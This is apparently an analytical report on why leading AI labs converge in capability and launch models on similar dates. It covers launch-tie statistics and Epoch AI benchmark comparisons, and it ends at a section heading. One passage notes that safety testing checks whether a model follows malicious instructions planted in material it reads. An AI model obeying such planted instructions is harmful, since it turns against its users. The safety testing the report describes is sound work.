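# Why leading AI labs reach similar capabilities and launch models at similar times

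## What has to be explained, and the possible explanations

On 22 September 2026, two leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, launched new models within hours of each other. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. This was an extreme case of a common pattern, in which the few companies at the top of the field tend to reach similar capabilities within months of one another and occasionally launch models on the same date. Most of the possible explanations are neither coordination nor coincidence, the two that people usually ask about.

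All three products are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce text and computer code. They can now work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

### The launches of 22 September 2026

Anthropic intended Opus 5.5 for long coding jobs, research and office work. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it does most work at the level of Claude Fable 5.1, the company's flagship, and costs 40% less to run than its July predecessor, Opus 5. Franzen (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Fable 5.1 was only a few weeks old at the time.

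OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which sit below its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. It had begun rolling out Astra on 3 September. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs* (Franzen, 2026) described Sol as a mid-priced model for repetitive work by programmers and analysts, such as reviewing code, and Luna as a high-volume model for simple jobs like summarising documents. Developers pay by the token, a fragment of a word. A million output tokens cost $20 from Opus 5.5, $10 from Sol and 50 cents from Luna. Anthropic had cut its price by a fifth, and OpenAI had cut its prices by half or slightly more.

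Reporters disagreed about how far apart the releases were. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters*, wrote that OpenAI followed "minutes later". The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna*, put the gap at around an hour, and Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, wrote only that the releases came within hours of each other. Riley and Willison both wrote that Anthropic released first.

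Nolan read the timing as a sign of heated rivalry, during a price war over business customers who have started to watch their AI bills. Willison noted that Anthropic cut the price of Opus 5.5 to match OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day that OpenAI halved its price for a Sol model. Both companies had called for slowing the growth of AI capability only days before. *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* (Campbell, 2026) therefore ran the line "I thought we were supposed to be slowing down the frontier" under its headline. Willison also recorded that xAI had launched Grok 4.7 and the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi had launched MiMo v2.6 the day before, so the launches could be seen as a cluster of four companies in two days.

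The coincidence was narrower than the headlines suggested, because most of what OpenAI and Anthropic put on sale that Tuesday was ability they already had, at a lower price. OpenAI was already selling a more capable model than Sol, and Anthropic was already selling one about as capable as Opus 5.5. Nolan therefore wrote that neither company had released a frontier model, in the sense of a major step up. That is a little too strong for Opus 5.5, which an independent tester's profile, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, ranked first of 212 in its class.

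### The frontier labs

A frontier lab is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which makes the Gemini models, are consistently in the group. xAI, Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are borderline, and whether they count depends on the month and on who is measuring. The group is small because few companies can pay for the chips, electricity and specialists. Membership is informal, and a lab that falls far enough behind is no longer called a frontier lab, which is part of why frontier labs look so close together.

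### How a model reaches the public

Work on a model starts with pretraining. The lab feeds a vast collection of text and other data to a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and repeatedly adjusts those numbers to make the network better at predicting what comes next. Pretraining takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months and gives the model most of its general knowledge.

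Post-training makes the network usable by training it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers and, increasingly, tasks with a checkable outcome, such as writing a program that has to run. A lab can post-train the same network several times, or use what it learned on an expensive model to make a cheap one. Riley reported that OpenAI built Sol and Luna with much the same training methods as Astra and then tuned them for cost.

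Safety testing overlaps with post-training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which sets out the model's risks, covers tests of whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, how skilled it is at attacking computer systems, and how readily it follows malicious instructions planted in the material it reads. Outside organisations do some of this testing. SiliconANGLE reported that for GPT-5.6, the generation before GPT-6, OpenAI used the equivalent of 700,000 hours on A100 chips, an older Nvidia processor, for automated tests alone, which is about a month of work for a thousand such chips.

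The lab then decides when to launch the model, meaning when to open it to customers or the public. Most of the technical work is done by this point, and the remaining questions are commercial and political, such as what to charge, whether enough chips are free to serve the demand, whether a government objects, and what a competitor is about to do. A lab can hold a finished model for weeks or release it in an afternoon, but it cannot pretrain a new model on the day it learns of a rival's.

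### Three dates for every model

A model has at least three dates: the day training finished, the day someone inside the lab first saw a particular ability, and the day of the public launch. They may not come in that order, because researchers test partly trained versions and may see an ability well before training ends.

Outsiders usually learn the launch date and sometimes get a hint about the other two. One hint for Opus 5.5 comes from METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic gave METR access to the model for ten business days before the launch on Tuesday 22 September, so a working version must have existed by about 8 September. Testers therefore already had the model when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his call for a slowdown in the middle of the month, though commentators later cited the model against that call. Training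 could have ended even earlier.

The release of GPT-5.6 is better documented. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that the company spent multiple weeks looking for weaknesses in the system and hardening it, and that it would begin with a limited preview because the US government had asked it to. MacRumors (2026) reported the preview on 26 June, with access only for a small group of trusted partners. Everyone else began to get the models on 9 July, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here, with a trio of options* (2026). OpenAI must therefore have had a testable version by early or middle June, about a month before the public did, and the US government's request accounted for some of the wait. A list of launches could reasonably use either 26 June or 9 July, so a rival model released on 8 July could count as nearly tied with GPT-5.6 or almost two weeks behind it.

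The delay between first seeing an ability and selling it varies across labs and models, so the order and timing of launches need not match the order and timing of discoveries. For example, two labs may launch models with the same ability within an hour of each other, even though one lab saw it months before the other.

### Three ways of being close

Models can converge in what they can do, so that customers could swap one for another; in how labs build them, with the same kind of network, similar data and similar training methods; and in when they come out. Each can easily happen without the others, though people tend to conflate them. Two labs that build models in nearly the same way may end up with unequal ones because one lab has several times as many chips. Two models may get the same score in different ways. A lab can launch a much weaker product on the same day as a rival, as OpenAI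 did with Luna.

The time scales also differ. Gaps in capability are measured in months, while the launch gaps that attract attention are measured in days or hours. Whatever explains why the launches on 22 September came within about an hour of each other cannot explain why both companies had strong, cheaper models ready that month. Similarly, if every lab had received the same new chip in the same quarter, that might explain why the models were ready in the same month, but not why both companies chose that Tuesday.

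### Six explanations

A common cause affects all the labs at once and can make their capabilities or launch dates similar without any contact between them. Examples include a new chip, a published method, and pressure from customers. The calendar can also be a common cause, because if every lab avoids weekends and holidays, the launches are concentrated on the remaining days.

Spillover is knowledge produced at one lab that reaches another through papers, staff who change jobs, suppliers, products that a rival can buy and study, or theft. It can overlap with common cause. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. This was a spillover from Google that also acted as a common cause for all the other labs.

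Reaction to rivals means that a lab, deciding alone, changes its plans because of what a competitor has done or what the lab expects it to do. In an agreement, two or more labs decide together what they will do, which is "coordination" in the strict sense.

Labs that launch often on independent schedules will sometimes launch on the same day by chance. The last of the six explanations is a selection effect: frontier labs look close together partly because people stop counting the ones that fall behind.

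| Explanation | Size of the time gap | If one lab slips | Records it should leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Months in capability; days only if the calendar is the cause | The others carry on | Chip deliveries, public papers, similar projects under way before either lab launched |
| Spillover | The time it takes to copy, with the same lab often leading | Followers slip too if the leader is late | Citations, hiring, unusual use of a rival's product, lawsuits |
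| Reaction to rivals | Hours to weeks in launch dates | The rival waits, or seizes the opening | Messages inside one lab about the other's plans; dates moved late |
| Agreement | Whatever the parties chose | The others wait or renegotiate | Messages between labs, meetings, a signed or published text |
| Chance | A wide spread, with a few very short gaps | Nothing changes elsewhere | Separate schedules, fixed early for reasons of each lab's own |
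| Selection effect | Small gaps among labs still on the list | The slower lab drops off the list | Former leaders that later rankings leave out |

The time between launches is the easiest evidence to observe but the least useful for telling the explanations apart, because a one-hour gap fits chance, reaction and agreement equally well. Delays are better evidence, because if one lab's delay changes another lab's launch date, the two schedules are connected and chance is ruled out. But outsiders seldom learn of delays, because labs rarely publish their original launch dates. Records would be the best evidence, but companies hold most of them internally, so a lack of public documents is only weak evidence against a reaction or an agreement.

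The choice between "coordination" and "coincidence" does little to explain what happened on 22 September. Nolan described both companies as facing cost-conscious customers and cheaper competitors whose models anyone can download. These shared pressures would push each company towards a cheaper model in the same season, even if it ignored the other. That would be neither coordination nor coincidence, because the two companies had the same reason to act. OpenAI also had a habit of following a flagship with lower-priced versions, as it had with GPT-5.6, so something like Sol and Luna was due that autumn anyway.

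The choice of day is harder to interpret. OpenAI must have had Sol and Luna ready, because no company can train, test and price two models in an hour. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT's new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models are faster, better*, reported that OpenAI compared Sol with Claude Opus 5, the model that Anthropic replaced that day. One would expect this if OpenAI had prepared its material before it could test Opus 5.5. The comparison is equally consistent with a date fixed weeks earlier and with a launch that OpenAI held ready until Anthropic announced its model. The second would be a deliberate reaction but not an agreement, since OpenAI would have needed nothing from Anthropic except its public announcement.

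Prices also match. Astra and Fable 5.1 both cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, and Sol costs the same as Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet 5. Either company could match the other's prices by reading its price list. Antitrust lawyers call similar behavior by competitors parallel conduct, and it does not by itself prove an agreement.

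## Are launch dates closer together than chance would put them?

Six labs made 41 main launches between November 2025 and October 2026. If each lab had picked its days at random, about two pairs of launches by different labs would have shared a date, or four to five pairs if the labs had launched only in the middle of the week. At least two pairs shared a date, which is no more than chance would produce, though a year of launches is too small a sample to rule out an occasional deliberate match. The counts and probabilities here and below are this report's own calculations.

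### The launch calendar

Labs release something almost every week, so a loose definition of a launch would produce as many coinciding launches as an analyst wanted. The analyst therefore has to define a launch before counting how many coincide.

A main launch here is the release of a new version of one of a lab's two most capable general-purpose model lines, such as Claude Fable and Claude Opus, or Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash. Smaller models and models for a single use, such as coding, quick chat, voice or cybersecurity, do not count. Models that a lab releases on the same day count as one launch. A preview counts if any customer can use it, and the finished version counts as a separate launch if the lab has improved the model since the preview. Later refreshes under the same name do not count. The launch date is the one the lab gives, if it gives one.

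Three of the six labs keep public logs. Google (2026) lists changes to its Gemini service by date, DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) does the same for DeepSeek's service, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) gives its launch dates since June. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) give the November 2026 dates for Google's models and Claude Fable 5.2. Two of the spring dates come from a weaker source, the unofficial comparison page *AI Model Tracker* (2026).

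Exact launch days are harder to find for Anthropic, xAI and Meta, so for most of their launches the table relies on *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code whose supplement lists 338 model releases by month. A number in brackets is the day of the month, and launches without one are dated only to the month.

| Month | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI | Meta | DeepSeek |
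|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro (18) | Grok 4.1 | | |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | | Gemini 3 Flash (17) | | | V3.2 (1) |
| Jan 2026 | | | | | | |
| Feb 2026 | | Opus 4.6 (5), Sonnet 4.6 (17) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19) | | | |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 (5) | | | Grok 4.20 | | |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 (23) | Opus 4.7 | | | Muse Spark | V4 preview (24) |
| May 2026 | | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash (19) | | | |
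| Jun 2026 | | Fable 5 | | | | |
| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 (9) | Opus 5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash (21) | Grok 4.5 | Muse Spark 1.1 | V4-Flash (31) |
| Aug 2026 | | | Gemini 3.7 Flash (13) | Grok 4.6 | Muse Spark 1.2 | V4-Pro (13) |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (3), GPT-6 Sol (22), GPT-6.1 Sol (29) | Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 (22) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (2) | Grok 4.7 (21) | Muse Spark 1.3 | V4.1-Flash (10) |
| Oct 2026 | | | Gemini 4 Argon (13) | | Muse Wonder | |
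| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Fable 5.2 (9) | Gemini 4 Carbon (10), Gemini 4 Neon (18) | | | |

The count covers the year from 1 November 2025 to 31 October 2026, so it excludes the last row of the table. It includes Grok 4.3, which the table leaves out because *Beyond Passing Tests* places the launch between March and May without a confirmed month.

The rule includes the tie of 22 September because Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol both belong to their makers' second line. It excludes another well-known tie, on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, because the OpenAI product is a coding model. Someone who thinks the two companies compete hardest on coding models could reasonably include that tie, which would raise the count by at least one.

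### How many ties chance would produce

Take one launch by lab A and one by lab B, and suppose that each is equally likely to fall on any of D days in the year. Whatever day A's launch falls on, B's has a 1 in D chance of landing on it too. If each lab makes m launches a year, there are m × m ways to pair a launch by A with a launch by B, so the expected number of shared dates for these two labs is m²/D. Among N labs there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs of labs. The expected number of same-day pairs in a year is therefore

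N(N − 1)/2 × m² / D.

With four labs and eight launches each a year, there are 6 pairs of labs and 64 combinations of launches for each pair, or 384 in all. If launch dates were random, dividing by 365 gives about 1.05 same-day pairs a year. The chance of at least one in a given year is about 65%.

Labs do not launch on every day of the year, though. If they launch only on Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays and skip the main holidays, about 150 possible launch days remain. The same 384 combinations then give about 2.6 same-day pairs a year, and the chance of at least one rises above 90%.

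Launches within three days of each other would be even more common by chance. In the same four-lab example, each launch has 24 launches by rivals in the same year. The window from three days before to three days after is seven days long, so if the labs ignore each other's schedules, each rival launch has a 7 in 365 chance of falling inside it. The chance that at least one of the 24 does so is 1 − (1 − 7/365)²⁴, or about 37%.

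Whether launches cluster matters to people who use them as natural experiments. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, looked at share prices in the five days around model releases. Around releases by frontier providers, companies whose shares tend to rise with AI use outperformed those at the other end of the range by 1.7%. If two rivals launch within the same five-day window, the price changes reflect investors' responses to both launches.

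### What the calendar shows

Of the six labs in the table, Anthropic made nine main launches in the year, OpenAI and Google eight each, xAI six, and Meta and DeepSeek five each. Because these counts differ, the calculation replaces m² with the product of the two labs' counts for each of the 15 pairs of labs, and these products add up to 693 combinations of launches. About 1.9 of these combinations would fall on the same day by chance if launches could happen on any day, and about 4.6 if they happened only on 150 favoured days.

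The calendar contains two certain or nearly certain same-day launches. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched on 22 September, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash came out on 13 August, the date DeepSeek gives for V4-Pro. There may be others, because another 47 pairs of launches share a month but lack an exact day for at least one launch. Chance alone would be expected to put between one and a half and four of those pairs on the same day. Even with these included, the total would be close to what independent schedules produce.

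The August tie shows how easily such a count can change. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, linked to the DeepSeek model on 12 August, when it was already available to programmers through a reseller. Time zones may explain the earlier date, since Beijing is 15 hours ahead of California in summer and the morning of 13 August in Beijing is the evening of 12 August in San Francisco. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), which compares current models, has the same problem and dates one Chinese launch by Shanghai time. If every launch were dated by Californian time, the number of certain ties might fall from two to one.

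Staged launches, such as GPT-5.6's, cause a similar problem. OpenAI dates GPT-6 Astra to 3 September, a day after Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with ChatGPT subscribers and developers to follow "in the coming days".

With numbers this small, only a very strong tendency to match dates would be detectable. For chance to be less than 5% likely to produce as many same-day pairs, the six labs would need at least five in a year if launches could fall on any day, and at least nine if they could fall on only 150 days. Two labs could deliberately match dates once or twice a year without raising the total enough to detect.

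The count of ties can also miss a launch that a lab hurried in response to a competitor's, if the model took weeks to get ready. 9to5Mac describes GPT-5.2, which OpenAI launched in December 2025, as a "code red" response to Gemini. Gemini 3 Pro had come out on 18 November.

Grouping launches by month gives a slightly different result from grouping them by day, and the month is known for nearly every launch. September 2026 had nine main launches, July had six, and January had none. If the 40 launches with a known month had fallen at random through the year, monthly counts this uneven would occur in about one year in fifteen, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The unevenness could reflect something that made models ready at several labs in the same season. It could also reflect a faster pace of launches in the second half of the year, which would fill the later months even if the labs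 ignored one another.

### Weekdays, conferences and holidays

Labs do favour certain weekdays. Of the 23 launches in the count with a known day, nine fell on a Thursday, eight on a Tuesday, two each on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and none on a weekend. Since 19 of the 23 came between Tuesday and Thursday, the estimate of 150 usable days is closer to the truth than 365. A shared working week is therefore enough to explain about half, and perhaps more, of the ties that look surprising on a 365-day calendar.

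Developer conferences, which companies announce months ahead, fix some launch dates. Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, the opening day of its I/O conference, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, the day of its own conference, DevDay. A launch at a conference is therefore unlikely to be a last-minute answer to a rival, but competitors also know the date and can plan around it. Conferences held in the same season also bring launches closer together without putting them on the same day.

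Holidays take the same days out of every lab's calendar. None of the six labs made a main launch in January 2026. When labs launch less around the new year, more launches fall in the remaining months, which raises the number of ties there.

Chinese labs also have to work around Lunar New Year. The holiday fell on 29 January in 2025, and DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January. *Beyond Passing Tests* also dates Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max and MiniMax's MiniMax-Text-01 to that month. In 2026 the holiday fell on 17 February, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models and Z.ai's GLM-5 came out that month. These dates fit a rush to finish before the holiday, although the February models are listed only by month, so some may have come out after the 17th. Such a rush would not affect the count above, because DeepSeek, the only Chinese lab in the table, made no main launch between 1 December and 24 April.

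### Choosing the ties afterwards

A more serious distortion is that people write about launches that nearly coincide, but rarely about launches eleven days apart. With six labs there are 15 possible pairs of rivals. An observer who has not set a rule in advance can also choose which products to include and how close their launches must be to count, so some combination will nearly always look striking.

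Anyone counting ties has the most freedom in deciding which minor models to include. *Beyond Passing Tests* lists 338 releases over 22 months, or about one every two days, even though it leaves out image, video and speech models. On 22 September, Google released two text-to-speech models. Counting them would turn the best-known tie of the year into a three-way tie, although a speech model is not a plausible response to Opus 5.5. Google's music model, Lyria 3.5, came out on 3 September, the same day as GPT-6 Astra.

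The dates carry some of this bias, because the exact day of a launch is easier to establish when reporters wrote about it coinciding with another. Counting ties only among launches with known days, and comparing that count with the number expected by chance among those launches, would therefore make the labs look more synchronised than they are.

### Sliding the calendars past one another

The formula above treats every launch as an independent draw, but a lab that has just launched a flagship seldom launches another the next week, so its launches are spaced more evenly than random dates would be. The formula also assumes a steady pace through the year, but the table shows that launches came faster after June.

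A better test shifts each lab's whole launch calendar forwards or backwards. This keeps the order and spacing of the lab's launches but breaks any connection with its rivals' dates. The test compares the number of ties in the real calendars with the number in many shifted versions, and calculates how often the shifted versions have at least as many. Shifting by whole weeks keeps each launch on the same weekday, and limiting the shift to about a month keeps it in roughly the same season.

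Exact dates are available for all 16 main launches by OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek from January to October 2026, which is enough to try this on a small scale. The test keeps OpenAI's dates fixed and shifts Google's and DeepSeek's schedules independently, in whole weeks, from four weeks earlier to four weeks later. That gives nine positions for each shifted schedule and 81 arrangements, including the real one.

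| | Real calendar | Average of the 81 arrangements | Arrangements with at least as many as the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-day pairs | 1 | 0.84 | 53 of 81 |
| Pairs within three days | 3 | 2.5 | 38 of 81 |

The real calendar is ordinary on both measures. It has three close pairs: GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's V4 preview in April, Gemini 3.7 Flash and V4-Pro in August, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra in September. Almost half of the hypothetical arrangements have at least three close pairs, though none of those pairs could result from the three companies reacting to each other.

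This is still a weak test, because it uses only sixteen launches and the 81 arrangements overlap so much that they contain less information than 81 independent ones would. The biggest gap is in its coverage of Anthropic, which was involved in the ties of both 5 February and 22 September. If any two labs time their launches against each other, Anthropic and OpenAI are the obvious candidates, but testing that pair properly would require the exact day of every Anthropic launch over several years.

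### Why a faster pace brings more ties

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures how often labs move forward, which is a separate question from when they launch. The paper describes a simulation of AI companies competing on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. To give the simulation a realistic pace, the researchers calculated a quantity they call K_advance from a public archive of scores kept by the research group Epoch AI.

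K_advance is the average number of months between successive dates on which a lab beat its own best score on a given benchmark. If a lab beat its record in January, April and September, the gaps are three and five months, so K_advance is four.

Dave and colleagues started with 24 benchmarks and dropped four whose entries arrived too often to reflect main releases. For three others, which the best models had nearly mastered, they ignored results after the leading score stopped rising. The table below compares their median for each lab with the lab's average gap between main launches in the year to October 2026.

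| Lab | Median K_advance, 2023–2026 (months) | Main launches, Nov 2025 to Oct 2026 | Average gap between launches (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.57 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic | 2.88 | 9 | 1.3 |
| xAI | 3.03 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Google | 3.58 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Meta | 4.75 | 5 | 2.4 |

The two measures differ partly because a launch counts towards K_advance only if the new model beats all the lab's earlier results on that benchmark, which a cheaper second-line model often doesn't do. The medians also pool more than three years of results, so they can't be used to tell whether the pace has changed. Meta's figure is less certain than the others because the company appears on only 9 of the 20 remaining benchmarks. OpenAI's average wait is 4.39 months, far above its median, because it had many short waits and a few long ones.

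If labs launched only models that set a new record, same-day pairs would be rare. The medians imply between two and a half and five advances a year for each of the five labs. At that rate, chance would produce about 0.4 same-day pairs a year if launches could fall on any of 365 days, and 0.9 if they were limited to 150. Most of the same-day pairs now expected by chance come from the cheaper and intermediate models that labs launch between records.

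The expected number of same-day launches grows with the square of the number of launches per lab. On a 365-day calendar, four labs with four launches each per year would produce a same-day pair by chance about once in four years. With eight launches each, they would produce about one pair a year, and with sixteen, about four. *Beyond Passing Tests* lists six Claude models for the first ten months of 2025 and twelve for the same months of 2026. If every lab doubled its output like this, same-day launches would become four times as common without any lab changing how it picks a date.

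## How close the labs' models are in capability

Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July 2026, the same day OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to everyone. (The launch calendar above gives only the month for Meta's model.) On Epoch AI's index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, the two models were about six months apart in capability. The gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models on that index ranged from zero to about five months during 2026. Google, xAI, Meta and the strongest Chinese labs were roughly four to six months behind the leader in August. Two models with the same index score can still differ widely on particular kinds of work.

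### One scale from many benchmarks

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because within a few years the best models go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into one scale. Results from models tested on several of the same benchmarks show which benchmarks are harder, and these overlaps make it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

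The mathematics comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

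Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the models' actual scores. It uses no information about who made a model, when, or with how much computing power. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to those two. The scale has no maximum, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

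These are the main scores from the autumn of 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the record for Claude Fable 5.2 in the 11 November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave most of the others in the issue of 23 October. GPT-6.2 Astra came out later and shares the top of the index with Fable 5.2, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

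| Model | Lab | Launch | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | 174 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | roughly level with Fable 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September | 169 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | 169 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 29 September | 168 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | September | 166 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 13 October | 166 |

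Differences of a point or two deserve little weight, because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole scale as results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166, three points below its October score, and Fable 5.1 164, two points below its October score. The ranking of two models can be more certain than their scores, because an error in the scale often moves both scores in the same direction. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 99% chance that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 and a 72% chance that it is more capable than Opus 5.5.

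### From points to months

To convert points into time, Epoch AI fits a straight line through the models that set a record when they launched. The record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI launched the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Reasoning models learn by trial and reward to work through a problem at length before answering. The trend for models without that training was 6 points a year. A five-point rise takes a little over four months at the current rate, compared with ten months at the old one.

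OpenAI was less than four months behind Anthropic in November. Fable 5.2 came out 67 days after GPT-6 Astra, and the record would normally rise about two and a half points in that time, so roughly half of the five-point gap comes from the later launch date. OpenAI then closed the whole gap within about a week, with a model it must already have had when Anthropic launched Fable 5.2.

The points are also hard to interpret because their size depends on the index's formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where nobody can show that the step from 85 to 100 is the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. A more reliable method is to look up when the leading lab first reached a given score. This uses only the order of the models, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the result.

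### Level on the index, far apart at work

Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work. In the October round, which Mantell and Stewart describe, six models each got 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task with no human help. The graders applied the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

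In November the two labs' newer models were far apart on Hong's tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, which was 17 percentage points below Fable 5.2, even though the two were roughly level on the index. It scored about five points higher on the index than GPT-6 Astra but did no better on these tasks. However, the test has only 11 tasks, so each one that one model gets completely right and the other completely wrong moves the gap by nine percentage points. Two such tasks would produce a difference of about this size.

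The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent produced work at least as good as the human professional's on 2.5% of projects. In its November announcement, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5.

Doubling the success rate may represent the same lead as five index points, measured in different units. In the ECI formula, a rise from 21% to 41.3% over five points requires a slope of about 0.19, which is close to ARC-AGI's slope. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 are also level on both measures. The freelance project results therefore fit the index quite well, unlike the office task results.

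A third test reverses the models' ranking on the office tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. They chose these fields because they expect frontier models to matter most there. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they rated it bad at software engineering. Customers choosing a model for one kind of work would find a clear winner on each of these tests, but not always the same one.

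### Why one number hides this

Epoch AI had good reason to expect that a single number could summarize a model's capability, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. It compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. Tests of different kinds agreed almost as well (0.68) as tests of the same kind (0.79). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the combination of scores that best accounts for the differences between models and found one dominant general dimension. The post calls the main remaining pattern "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

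Most of that agreement may come from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. As a simplified example, suppose a model's score on each test is its general capability plus a strength or weakness specific to that test, and that the test-specific part has a standard deviation of 3 points. If general capability has a standard deviation of 12 points, as it might across several years of models, the correlation between two tests is 144/(144 + 9), or 0.94. Among rival models released in the same month, the standard deviation of general capability might be only 2 points, and the correlation would be 4/(4 + 9), or 0.31.

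In September, Lee put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall. Astra scored 170 on an index made only from maths benchmarks, but on one made from software benchmarks it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. The differences due to the labs' specialities were therefore larger than the overall gap between their models, though they are small compared with the 48 points that separate the original GPT-4 from Fable 5.2.

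### Chinese and open-weight models

Every model that has set a record on the index since 2023 came from the United States. In a comparison running to about the start of 2026, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, which allows a newer estimate of the gap. Epoch AI scored the model at 157.3, the highest of any Chinese model up to mid-August. That is just above GPT-5.3-Codex, which set a record on 5 February, and just below GPT-5.4 Pro, which set the next one on 5 March. Kimi K3 was therefore between four and a half and five and a half months behind the American frontier at launch. The 90% interval for its score, 154.7 to 159.7, is consistent with a gap of about three to seven months. GPT-6 Astra came out seven weeks later with an initial score of 166, and the distance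 to the leader grew from five points to nearly nine, or more than seven months.

Open-weight models are models that anyone can download and run, and many of the best are Chinese. An early estimate by Epoch AI put them three months behind the best models. Its update gave an average lag of four months since January 2026 and an average gap of eight points. These figures seem inconsistent, because eight points is nearly seven months of progress at the current rate. Epoch AI compares the eight-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched eight and a half months apart. Perhaps the four-month figure mostly reflects the moments when an open model had just caught up, whereas the eight-point figure also covers the periods in between.

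More specialised tests show longer lags. Mantell and Stewart reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October on a cybersecurity version of the index, between GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April, a lag of six to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Six or seven months is a better guess for late 2026 than four. That lag is still short, and one suggested reason is distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

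### How much of the closeness comes from the tests

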